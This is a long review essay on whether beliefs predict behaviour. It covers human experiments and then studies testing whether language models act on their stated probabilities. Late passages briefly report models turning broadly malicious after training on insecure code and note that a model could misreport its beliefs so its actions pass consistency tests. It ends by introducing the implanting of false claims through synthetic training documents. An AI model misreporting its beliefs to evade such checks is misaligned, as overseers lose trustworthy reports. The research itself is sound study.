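Adams and Dickinson worked out what guided their rats by changing how much the rats liked the food and then measuring how often they pressed the lever. Researchers who study people can change a belief instead. They give information to a randomly chosen group, check that the group's beliefs have changed, and later compare its behaviour with that of people who did not get the information. Because people are assigned at random, the groups should otherwise be alike.

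Comparing what people say they believe with what they do is easy, but it can mislead us about whether the belief causes the behaviour. *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 3,000 people in which those who doubted that such campaigns change anyone's mind also supported them less, as one would expect if the doubt lowered their support. The researchers then gave a random selection of respondents evidence on how often the campaigns fail. This strongly changed their beliefs about the campaigns but had no detectable effect on their support. Perhaps people who dislike a campaign for other reasons also tend to think it useless.

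Behaviour can also shape beliefs. Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) note in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, a review of research on changing behaviour, that people who know more about finance handle their money better. The correlation is 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It is only 0.09 when researchers measure the behaviour after the knowledge rather than before it. One possible reason is that people learn about finance partly by managing their money.

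### Telling schoolboys what education pays

*The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (Jensen, 2010) describes an experiment in which a changed belief did change behaviour. In 2001 Jensen surveyed 2,250 boys in the Dominican Republic who were in eighth grade, the last compulsory year of school. On average they thought that finishing secondary school would raise their monthly earnings at age 30 to 40 by 329 pesos, or about 9 per cent. He had also surveyed adults, and found that the difference among men of that age was 1,299 pesos, or about 41 per cent.

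At a random half of the 150 schools, interviewers ended the survey by telling the boys what men with and without secondary schooling earned. Four to six months later, these boys had raised their estimate of the extra earnings from secondary school by 366 pesos more than the other boys had. Over the next four years, they completed an average of 0.20 more years of school than the others. About 59 per cent of them returned to school the following year, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and 32 per cent finished secondary school, compared with 30 per cent. The difference in returning is borderline statistically significant, and the difference in finishing could easily be due to chance.

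The effect depended heavily on family income. Boys from the poorer and better-off halves of the sample raised their estimates by similar amounts, 344 and 386 pesos. But the better-off boys completed 0.33 more years of school, and the poorer boys only 0.04 more, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jensen's explanation is that poor families could neither afford to keep a son in school nor borrow the money to do so, however much they thought it would pay.

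The poorer boys also started with lower estimates, so an increase of the same size may have left more of them short of the point where school seemed worthwhile, though Jensen considers this explanation less likely. Similarly, the confidence of the driver choosing between the bridge and the long road that the bridge was open could rise from 0.4 to 0.6 without changing her route.

Even among all the boys who did not hear the figures, differences in what they expected to gain from schooling explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the differences in how long they stayed. Seventy per cent did not finish secondary school, and Jensen estimated that closing the whole gap between perceived and measured returns would lower that share by about nine percentage points. As with Bryan and the cheque, the new belief did not have to be accurate to keep a boy in school. Economists find the returns to schooling hard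 to estimate, but if Jensen's figure was too high, the boys who believed it had the same reason to stay.

Later trials in Peru also found effects on schooling. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Choosing a Better Future* summarises one that used videos and a tablet app to tell families about the benefits of education. Students and parents raised their estimates of the financial benefits, and fewer students dropped out, in both urban and rural areas. The videos reduced child labour among girls in urban areas but had no effect on it in rural areas.

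In 2020, when the pandemic had closed Peru's schools, the education ministry put the videos on national television as a short soap opera. Gallego, Molina and Neilson (2024), in *Lights, Camera, School*, studied the ministry's phone calls encouraging families to watch. Their sample included about 80,000 families, and the schools whose families would be called were chosen at random. The calls reduced dropout the following year by about 0.6 percentage points, from 10.2 per cent. This probably understates the information's effect, because only about half of the families chosen for calls received the invitation to watch, and families in the other group could watch too. But a call from the ministry might encourage a family in other ways, and Gallego and colleagues have only suggestive evidence that the programme, rather than the call, made the difference.

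### Correcting a candidate's claims

Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, ran two experiments during the 2016 American presidential campaign. Donald Trump had suggested in his speech to the Republican convention that violent crime was rising steeply. Some participants read a news article about the speech, and others read the same article with a fact-check showing that crime had fallen over the long term. Trump's supporters in one sample averaged 4.17 without the fact-check and 3.31 with it, on a five-point scale where higher numbers mean that crime has gone up. The average was about 3.6 when the article included both the fact-check and a quote from Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the figures.

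His supporters accepted the correction, although they rated the article containing it as less accurate and less fair. But they liked him as much as before.

The other experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate, when Trump said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Some participants then read that unemployment had fallen in both states. Trump supporters who read this became more accurate about unemployment by about half a point on a five-point scale. Five days later, they were somewhat less likely than his other supporters to say he had won the debate, but no less likely to say they would vote for him.

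The experiments measured what people said about the candidate, not how they voted, and could have missed a very small effect. Still, the results contrast strikingly with those for Jensen's boys, since beliefs changed in both cases. What a boy will earn bears directly on whether to stay in school. A voter who supports a candidate because of his policies, or because she dislikes his opponent, can learn that he was wrong about crime and still have nearly all her reasons for voting for him.

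If that is the explanation, correcting many claims should have more effect than correcting one. Michael Aird and colleagues found some evidence for this in a 2018 study, *Does truth matter to voters?* Australians read a mixture of true and false statements by politicians. Fact-checks hardly affected support for a politician when true and false statements were equal in number, but reduced it considerably when false statements outnumbered true ones by four to one. This may be because a long run of false claims is better evidence than a single one that a politician is careless or dishonest.

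### Beliefs about prices and shares

Economists have studied beliefs and spending using unusually good records of what people do. Someone who expects prices to rise faster has a reason to buy sooner. If people who expect higher inflation spend more, this could be why, but it could also be that people who plan to spend more assume that others will too, and that prices will rise as a result. *The Causal Effects of Inflation Expectations on Households' Beliefs and Actions* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2024) reviews experiments that separate these explanations.

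The two ran one of them with Michael Weber in 2018, using American households that already recorded their shopping for a market-research company. They told randomly chosen groups the latest inflation rate, an official forecast or the central bank's target, all close to 2 per cent. The households' expectations moved most of the way towards the figure they had heard. A rise of one percentage point in expected inflation led a household to spend about 1 per cent more on everyday goods over the following three to six months. The estimates were much less precise when the researchers used the spending people remembered instead of the company's records.

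Yet households that came to expect higher inflation became less likely to make large purchases of durable goods. On the simple theory, they should have hurried to buy these too. A later experiment by Georgarakos and colleagues, with households in 11 European countries, suggests why they did not. People who expect higher inflation also tend to be less sure what inflation will be, and uncertainty makes them put off big purchases. When the researchers separated the two effects, higher expected inflation made people more likely to buy durable goods, and greater uncertainty made them less likely to. The information had changed two beliefs with opposite effects on buying, so an observer who measured only expected inflation would have thought that people were acting against their beliefs.

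For investors, theory gives a figure to compare behaviour with. In a standard model by the economist Robert Merton, the share of her wealth that an investor should hold in equities is

(expected return − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of returns).

Suppose an investor's risk aversion is 4, a common assumption, and the standard deviation of yearly returns is 20 per cent, so the variance is 0.04. If she comes to expect returns one percentage point higher, her equity share should rise by 0.01 / (4 × 0.04), or about 6 percentage points.

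In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) compared the returns that clients of Vanguard, a large American investment company, expected with how they invested. Vanguard surveyed its clients every two months, and the revised version of the paper matches 46,419 responses with the clients' holdings and trades. The average respondent had more than half a million dollars at Vanguard, so these choices mattered. Investors who expected returns one percentage point higher held only 0.7 percentage points more of their wealth in equities, about a tenth of what the standard model of portfolio choice implies.

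Much of the gap seems to arise because people rarely trade. Changes in an investor's beliefs barely predicted when she would trade, but when she did, they helped predict whether she bought or sold equities and how much. Giglio and colleagues also estimate that an investor who checks her portfolio, trades often, is confident in her beliefs and has a tax-advantaged account responds to her beliefs about three times as strongly as the average investor. They describe this as close to what the model implies, although the response is still only about 2 percentage points (three times 0.7).

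A hypothetical choice removes many of these obstacles. In *Beliefs and Portfolios*, Beutel and Weber (2025) asked people to divide an imaginary portfolio, and people's answers responded to their beliefs about as strongly as Merton's model implies they should. So people may know what their beliefs imply for their investments and still not adjust their real accounts. However, an imaginary trade costs nothing, and people who have just stated a belief may want their next answer to agree with it.

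The Vanguard data alone cannot show that beliefs caused the trades. *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (2026) adds an experiment with customers of an online bank. Some of them believed that share prices tend to recover after a fall, which is a reason to buy when the market drops. The researchers told a random half of the customers that past returns have been almost no guide to later returns. When the market crashed months later, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, customers who had originally believed in recoveries bought significantly less equity if they had been told this than if they had not. Before the crash, the new belief had given them no occasion to act differently, so anyone who checked their accounts then might have concluded that it had no effect.

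### How much behaviour changes on average

Most attempts to change behaviour by informing people have had less success. Albarracín and colleagues collected meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), which show that campaigns aimed at knowledge or beliefs usually have negligible effects. They report many of these effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and treat a d below 0.2 as negligible and one of 0.8 or more as large. Education about climate change has an effect on behaviour of d = 0.09. Neither general information about vaccines nor the correction of false claims about them noticeably increases vaccination. Interventions work better when they build habits, provide social support or make the desired behaviour easier.

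These averages don't show that beliefs are unimportant. Albarracín and colleagues classify interventions by what each is meant to change, without checking in each case that it did. A leaflet telling smokers that smoking is dangerous may fail because they already knew. Some campaigns also supply facts that have little to do with the decision people face.

Studies of the "growth mindset", the belief that one can become more able through effort, avoid the first of these problems. Even in the experiments that succeeded in instilling this belief, students' academic performance improved by only 0.04 standard deviations. But the belief may not improve a student's marks if she doesn't know how to study more effectively.

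An intention is closer to action than a belief, since someone who intends to exercise has already decided to. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran published a meta-analysis of 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, the experiments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's d) and changed behaviour by 0.36. The average person in the treated groups therefore had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of people in the comparison groups, but did more of the intended behaviour than about 64 per cent of them.

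Ryan Rhodes and Lori Dickau did a similar meta-analysis in 2012, of 11 experiments on physical activity. Intentions rose by a d of 0.45, but behaviour rose by only 0.15. In both meta-analyses, stronger intentions tended to produce more of the behaviour, but behaviour changed much less than intentions did. The gap may be even larger for interventions that start with a belief, because the belief first has to lead to an intention.

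### Children who know the rule but break it

In most of these studies, the people who failed to act may not really have had the belief. That seems less likely for the three-year-olds whom Philip Zelazo, Douglas Frye and Tanya Rapus described in 1996. In their task, a child sorts pictures of, for example, red cars and blue flowers into two trays, one marked with a blue car and the other with a red flower. The child first plays the colour game, in which red cars go with the red flower. Then the experimenter announces a switch to the shape game, in which red cars go with the blue car.

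Most three-year-olds keep sorting by colour. If the experimenter asks where the cars go in the shape game, they point to the correct tray but then put the next car in the wrong one. Most children can switch by the age of four or five.

The children's desires don't easily explain this, since they gain nothing by playing the game wrongly. Nor does it seem to be a habit like Ben's driving to the bridge, because three-year-olds can get stuck after sorting a single card by the first rule. The usual explanation is that they can't yet control their responses well enough. The red car's colour still draws their attention, and they can't ignore it and follow the rule they have just repeated.

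Yuko Munakata and Benjamin Yerys suspected that the children's knowledge was weaker than it looked. "Where do the cars go?" doesn't mention colour, so it is easier than deciding where to put a red car. In 2001 they asked children questions that mentioned both features, such as where the red cars go in the shape game. The children did about as badly on these questions as they did at sorting. This suggests that three-year-olds grasp the new rule well enough to answer an easy question but not well enough to overcome a competing rule. The gap between what children say and what they do may therefore exist largely because the questions they are usually asked are easier than the sorting.

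### Acting on delusions

People with delusions often state what they believe with complete conviction. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler noticed more than a century ago that patients who called themselves emperors or popes mostly went on doing ordinary chores in the hospital. In the Capgras delusion, a person is convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to her, such as her husband. Many patients with this delusion never look for the missing person or call the police. (Some philosophers doubt that a delusion someone professes but does not act on is a belief at all.)

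Most patients may not behave like Bleuler's emperors. In a 1993 study of 83 patients with delusions who had recently been admitted to hospital, Simon Wessely and colleagues found that 60 per cent reported having acted on a delusion at least once, although violence was uncommon. The figure may be too high for people with delusions in general, because people are often admitted to hospital for something they did.

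Observers can also miss actions that consist of avoiding something. In 2007, Daniel Freeman and colleagues asked 100 patients who believed that others meant to harm them whether they had done anything in the past month to keep themselves safe. Ninety-six had, and most often they had avoided places or situations they thought dangerous. If a man thinks his neighbours are plotting against him and wants to be safe, we would expect him to stay at home, even though he may then seem to be doing nothing about the plot.

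Patients' feelings about a delusion also seem to affect whether they act on it. In a companion paper to Wessely's, Alec Buchanan and colleagues found that patients were more likely to report acting on a delusion if it had made them sad, frightened or anxious. In a 2013 study of 458 people in East London who were having a first episode of psychosis, Jeremy Coid and colleagues found that delusions of persecution, conspiracy and being spied on were linked to serious violence through the anger they caused.

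These findings are correlations, but they fit the view that a belief moves people to act only when combined with a desire. Fear gives someone who feels persecuted a reason to hide, and anger a reason to attack. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti has suggested that some patients don't act on their delusions because their illness has weakened their general motivation. Loss of motivation is a common symptom of schizophrenia, so this could explain the inaction of some of Bleuler's patients who believed they were emperors. It would not explain a Capgras patient who leads an active life but makes no effort to find the husband she believes has been replaced.

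### Why people do not act on what they believe

Some of the gap between belief and behaviour comes from measuring the wrong belief. In 1979 the psychologists Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard published a two-year study of married women's use of the contraceptive pill. The women's general attitude to birth control had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether they used the pill. A woman may approve of birth control but use another method, or want a child. The correlation was 0.32 for their attitude to the pill itself, 0.53 for their attitude to using it, and 0.57 for their attitude to using it during those two years. Albarracín and colleagues likewise find that attitudes to a particular behaviour predict it better than general attitudes do.

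People also misreport their beliefs. American Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions about the economy or a war. John Bullock and colleagues showed in 2015 that the difference shrinks by more than half when people are paid a small amount for each correct answer. At least some of them had given answers only to support their party, and we should not expect people to act on such answers.

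Random errors in people's answers also weaken the apparent link between belief and behaviour, but they cannot fully explain why it is so weak. In the simplest case, the measured effect equals the true effect multiplied by the share of the variation in answers that is not error. For error alone to reduce the effect of about 6 percentage points implied by the model to the 0.7 that Giglio and colleagues measured, it would have to make up nearly nine-tenths of the variation in investors' answers. Yet 40 to 60 per cent of that variation came from some investors being consistently more optimistic than others across surveys. Even if all the rest were error, and these consistent differences made up only 40 per cent of the variation, the true effect would be 0.7 / 0.4, or about 1.8 percentage points, which is less than a third of what the model implies.

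Competing desires explain other cases. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 students at a theological seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of those who thought they had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. Some of the students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but they were not significantly more likely to help. The hurried students presumably believed as firmly as the others that people should help a stranger in distress. But they also wanted to keep their promise to the experimenter, who was waiting for them, though some may have been too rushed to notice that the man needed help.

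The poorer boys in Jensen's study may have faced a similar conflict if their families needed their wages. But if a family has no money for school, changing what it wants would make no difference. Psychologists and economists often call both "barriers", but on the standard account of action, someone with conflicting desires acts on the stronger one, whereas a lack of money removes the option.

People may also want to do something, have the means, and still not do it. At Yale in the 1960s, Howard Leventhal and colleagues tried to persuade students to get a tetanus injection. A frightening booklet made students more inclined to get one than a milder booklet did, but no more likely to go. Some students also received a campus map with the health centre marked on it and were asked to plan when to go. About 28 per cent of them got the injection, compared with 3 per cent of those who received only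 a booklet. The students were in their final year and already knew where the health centre was, so they can hardly have learned anything new from the map. It probably helped them connect their intention with a time and a route.

This explanation also fits the investors who changed their minds but did not trade, and part of what Webb and Sheeran found. In their meta-analysis, strengthening people's intentions had less effect on a behaviour when they had little control over it, and when they performed it often and in the same circumstances, which is how habits form.

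Weakness of will is a different case, which Davidson defined in a 1970 essay as intentionally doing one thing while believing that one could do something else and that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Socrates thought this impossible because, in his view, nobody willingly chooses what they believe to be worse. The students who never got round to a tetanus injection are not clear examples, since many may have forgotten. The hurried seminary students are not clear examples either, since they may have decided that being on time mattered more.

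Better evidence comes from people who expect to give in to temptation and take precautions. In a trial in the Philippines, which Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman published in 2010, smokers could put their own money into an account for six months, and would lose it all if they then failed a nicotine test. Someone who was sure she would do what she thought best would not need such a threat. Eleven per cent of the smokers offered the account accepted. Six months later, smokers who had been offered it were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who had not, and the difference was similar in a surprise test after a year.

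The contract doesn't show what a smoker believes at the moment she lights a cigarette. She may still think it would be better not to smoke, in which case her will is weak in Davidson's sense. Or she may have persuaded herself that one cigarette will do no harm, in which case she acts on what she believes at the time and regrets it later. Holton argues that most of what people call weakness of will involves giving up a resolution too easily, often through such a change of mind. A 1983 experiment by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller supports him. Children waiting for a treat they preferred valued it less as the wait went on, so some who gave up may no longer have thought it worth waiting for.

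To tell weakness of will from a change of mind, researchers have to ask people close to the time when they act. In a 2012 study, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues signalled 205 German adults several times a day for a week and asked about any desires they had felt in the previous half hour. People acted on about 70 per cent of the desires they had not tried to resist and on 17 per cent of those they had tried to resist. Those lapses look like weakness of will, though some people may have changed their minds shortly before giving in.

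## Can the behaviour of language models be predicted from their beliefs?

People may give consistent answers only because they remember what they said before, so it is hard to tell whether the answers come from a single belief. A language model normally starts each conversation with no record of any other. Researchers can therefore ask it for an opinion about a case in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another, and check whether the decision fits the opinion.

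Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used 16 questions about each case to study whether attributing a belief to a model helps an observer predict what it will do. For interpretationists, a model has a belief if attributing that belief to it helps in this way.

### One number for sixteen answers

One of Smolin and Wilder's cases is a 70-year-old man who reports no diabetes or high blood pressure. In one conversation, the model had to estimate the probability that he has chronic kidney disease. In others, it had to decide whether to screen him, or whether to accept a bet that pays out if he has the disease. Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, underlies all 16 answers, and they read it as the model's degree of belief that he is ill. An observer estimates *z* from some of the answers and uses it to predict the rest.

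For a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to screen the man, the formula is

logit P(yes | *z*) = α + β × logit(*z*), where β > 0.

The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). Smolin and Wilder estimate α and β separately for each question. Together, α and β determine the model's threshold, the value of *z* at which yes and no are equally likely, and β determines how sharply the model switches between them around that value. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If β is 2, the model will recommend screening about 16 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.1 and about 75 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.3. If β is 10, it will almost never recommend screening at 0.1 and almost always recommend it at 0.3. The driver who takes the bridge whenever she is more than 0.625 confident that it is open has a perfectly sharp threshold.

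Desires affect how high the threshold for acting should be. A model that treats missing a sick patient as much worse than screening a healthy one should have a low threshold, just as a driver with a train to catch should have a high one.

Because β is positive, a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely. If *z* is the model's confidence that the man is ill, a rise in *z* should never make the model less likely to screen him, because screening makes more sense for people who are ill. Without some such limit, any set of answers would pass the test, even if *z* were not a degree of belief in anything. An observer could write a model's yes-or-no answers as ones and zeros after a decimal point, call the result *z*, and recover every answer from it, however chaotic the answers were.

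Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three areas. For kidney disease, the models read profiles of participants in an American health survey. For Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, they read the transcript of a game up to some point and had to answer questions such as whether they would vote to eliminate a certain player. For social science, they read descriptions of experiments and had to predict which of two groups would have the higher average result.

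Three of the 16 questions asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for decisions. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. The three instructions in a set might be to screen the man if his probability of disease was at least 20 per cent, to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless screening, and to consider a bet that wins four points if he is ill and loses one if he isn't. An agent that maximises its expected score should switch from no to yes at the same degree of belief in all three.

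Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. They measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It was between about 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable of their nine models, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in these models' answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models, whose choices followed *z* only loosely. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more complicated curves, did not improve the predictions.

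An observer might predict a model's bets well only because she had already seen how it bets in other cases. Smolin and Wilder therefore fitted the formula to two of the three kinds of matched decision and tested it on the third. They did the same with three areas. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate in both tests and when the two were combined, and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions became far less accurate, so an observer would have to learn such a model's habits again in each setting.

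An observer usually needs only a few answers to predict a model's behaviour. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance available from all the other answers together. The stated probability was a poorer guide to the behaviour of weaker models. These models also often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in another way, but this effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief that shift their choices in the right direction, but that they may not hold them as probabilities.

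Some of the coherence probably comes from the prompts. In four of the thirteen decisions, the model was told to act if a probability reached a stated level, which is more or less an instruction to form a degree of belief and use it. But the strongest models also came close to acting on a threshold in the plain decisions, which did not mention probabilities, odds or costs.

### Why stated beliefs and choices come apart

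Several other studies have found language models acting against their stated beliefs. How far this conflicts with Smolin and Wilder's results depends partly on how closely one expects stated beliefs and actions to match. A stated probability may be a slightly noisy measure of whatever guides the choice, so anyone who treats it as the belief itself will find discrepancies.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition such as heart disease or diabetes and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses in diagnosis, the diagnosis should add no information about who is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 20 of them. If those 20 are ill more often than the other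 80, the model has used information missing from its stated probability.

The researchers found such extra information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though the amount was modest for the stronger models. Taking the diagnosis into account reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5. As the stated probability rose, choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly failed to do so in only one.

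This is less of a problem for Smolin and Wilder than it seems. If each stated probability is a noisy reading of *z*, the diagnosis will contain some information that the stated probability lacks, even when both depend on *z*. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from all 16 answers and found that the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the true outcome. However, their estimate used those same decisions, which makes the test easier to pass.

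Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found a larger mismatch in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, where they asked seven models to bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models first stated how confident they were and then chose a side at the market's odds. At most 79 per cent of a model's bets were on the side that its stated confidence implied would be profitable, and for some models the share was below half. A model's choices under two different betting instructions had a correlation of about 0.9, so the bets were not random.

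One possible explanation is that the models bet on whichever outcome they thought more likely. If a model gives an event a 70 per cent chance and the market gives it 90 per cent, the profitable bet by the model's own estimate is against the event, even though the model thinks it will probably happen. Pal and colleagues had checked that most of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but that check would not have revealed this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. A model that made the mistake would still be acting on its belief about the event, but it would have misunderstood the bet.

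Differences in capability also explain some of the disagreement. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models, all older than the best ones in Smolin and Wilder's study. Models that did better on a task also tended to act more consistently with their confidence, with a correlation that averaged about 0.5 across experiments. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

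How much a model reasons before it answers may matter as much as its size. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied six small models that had to state a probability and choose an action in the same reply. In one case, the models decided whether to support a student who might drop out of university. The penalty was 100 for offering unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to support a student who then dropped out, so support was worthwhile if the chance of dropping out was above about 9 per cent. When the models answered at once, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had just given, and the larger models did hardly any better. When they first worked through the problem in writing, three of the six contradicted themselves only 5 to 8 per cent of the time. Smolin and Wilder's prompts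 all asked for reasoning first.

Mentioning costs also changed the small models' stated probabilities, by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation when they answered immediately. The cost of supporting a student has no bearing on whether he will drop out, so something like a desire was distorting a belief. The researchers then trained each model on examples that paired its own earlier probability with the action it justified. Both faults became less common, even in subjects the training had not covered, but the models still had trouble when the costs were presented in an unfamiliar form. The original failures therefore seem to come at least partly from a lack of skill in applying a belief.

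According to *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), language models playing poker very reliably carried out the conclusion they had stated, but less reliably drew a conclusion that followed from their own reasoning. They might correctly state a rule about the odds, then hedge and reach a more cautious decision.

Neither capability nor noise easily explains the results of Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They let models either answer hard exam questions or abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored nothing. With confidence *c* in its answer, a model should answer only if

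*c* − λ(1 − *c*) ≥ 0, which means *c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

For a penalty of 10, the required confidence is about 0.91, and for a penalty of 100 it is 0.99. Yet models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. DeepSeek V3.2, which was also one of Smolin and Wilder's nine models, had an average stated confidence of about 0.85 on the hardest exam, so it should often have abstained. At penalties of 10 or more, its choices agreed with the rule only 18 per cent of the time. A version that reasoned at length did even worse. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

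These models seem to have a strong inclination to answer, which the points in the prompt did not override. On the standard account of action, someone who knows an agent's belief but is wrong about its desires will predict the wrong action, and that may have happened here. If a model answers regardless of the penalty, its behaviour is very predictable, but its confidence plays no part in the prediction. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not match its real confidence. Confidence in one's own answer may also guide behaviour less than a belief about a patient or a werewolf does.

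Role-play raises a different difficulty. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) had three models play people of various ages, political views and personalities in the Trust Game. A player has $10 and decides how much to send to a stranger. The experimenter triples that amount, and the stranger chooses how much to give back. Before the game, the researchers asked each model how traits such as age would affect the amount sent.

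When the models forecast dollar amounts, the median rank correlation between their forecasts and their behaviour in the role-play was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. All three greatly overestimated how much an open personality would matter. Reminding the models of their own forecasts brought the behaviour of the two Llama models closer to those forecasts but moved Gemma's further away. When the researchers supplied altered forecasts instead, no model followed them well. The correlations are rough because each is based on 50 characters, and a trait with two values, such as whether a character is a US citizen, can only give a correlation of 1 or −1.

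Mannekote and colleagues use "beliefs" to mean a model's forecasts of how certain kinds of people behave. But someone playing a wary pensioner should act on what the pensioner believes about the stranger, not on a generalisation about pensioners. The role-play prompt told the model to include its belief, desire and intention in its answer, but the researchers compared the amounts only with the earlier forecasts. The study therefore shows that these models, which are now old, predicted their own role-play poorly. It is much weaker evidence that an agent's choices conflict with the beliefs it is acting on.

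### What holds the belief?

If a model can play a pensioner in one conversation and a student in another, it is not obvious whose beliefs an experimenter measures. Smolin and Wilder infer *z* from 16 separate conversations, so *z* seems to belong to the trained model, which those conversations have in common. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the trained model and other candidates for the mind, if there is one, behind a language model's words.

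In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers ties the holder of what he calls quasi-beliefs to the thread of a conversation, whichever model continues it. He rejects the trained model as the holder, partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires would describe it. He also rejects the hardware, because a company may process successive parts of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Another candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, which Beckmann and Butlin call a virtual instance. But some services switch to another model partway through, and Chalmers wants to say that the user is still talking to the same thing.

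Jonathan Birch doubts that anything mind-like lasts through a conversation, because only the transcript and the unchanging model connect one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores intermediate results for each earlier piece of text and uses them to produce the next piece. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st piece draws on 64,000 connections to these stored results. Birch could answer that the same model could recompute these results from the transcript. But a different model would compute different results, which somewhat supports Beckmann and Butlin's preference for the virtual instance over the thread.

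Smolin and Wilder tested part of this dispute. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 30 cases from each area and had each model reason about every case five separate times, without settling on a number. They then made five copies of the conversation after each piece of reasoning and asked every copy for a probability. Which piece of reasoning a copy contained typically accounted for about half the variation in the answers to a case. It should have made no difference if the belief belonged entirely to the trained model.

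In a second version of the experiment, they asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, sometimes much better. But an observer could generally still predict something from the other conversations. Whether to look at one conversation or many therefore depends on the prediction. Many conversations are useful for predicting how a model will generally judge a certain patient, while what it has already written in a particular game of Werewolf is more useful for predicting how it will vote in that game.

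Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that beliefs belong to a persona, such as the helpful assistant that most commercial models present. The persona could exist within one conversation or across many. Part of their evidence is that some models behaved maliciously in general after further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, as if they had taken on an evil character.

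*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) makes that evidence look weaker. The researchers asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had another model group the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly consistent, taking the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question. But a model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities across 20 answers when asked who it was. Another model, whose training data matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to bring up Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?"

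It is hard to say what such a model believes about itself across conversations. Its answers look more like a strong association than the outlook of a character. For the leading models, whose answers barely vary, the beliefs could plausibly belong to either the trained model or its usual persona, and these questions cannot distinguish between the two.

### What accurate prediction leaves open

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. Every one of the 16 prompts about the man with possible kidney disease contains his age and medical history. A model might use a separate process to answer each prompt, and the answers could still fit one hidden number because every process responds to the same facts, just as two thermometers with no shared parts agree because they are in the same room. The branching experiment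 does not rule this out. It varied the reasoning while keeping the patient's details the same, but the later answers in each branch could all draw on the reasoning written there, with no further state behind them.

An interpretationist may accept tests that look only at a model's answers, but a representationalist will want to find the belief inside the model. Showing that the belief causes the choice also requires evidence that changing the belief changes the choice, which accurate prediction does not provide. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass such tests by misreporting its beliefs and choosing its actions to match the reports.

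These tests also provide little evidence of whether the beliefs are true. Smolin and Wilder estimate *z* from a model's answers alone, so a model that is confidently wrong about a patient can be just as predictable as one that is right.

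## When a language model is taught a false or unproven claim, does it act on it?

Jensen changed schoolboys' beliefs by telling them what education pays, but he could tell each boy only once and couldn't be sure that the boy absorbed it. Researchers can teach a language model a claim more thoroughly by generating thousands of documents that treat it as true and training the model on them. They can then watch what the model does. If the claim contradicts what the model had learned before, they can also be fairly sure that the model got it from those documents.

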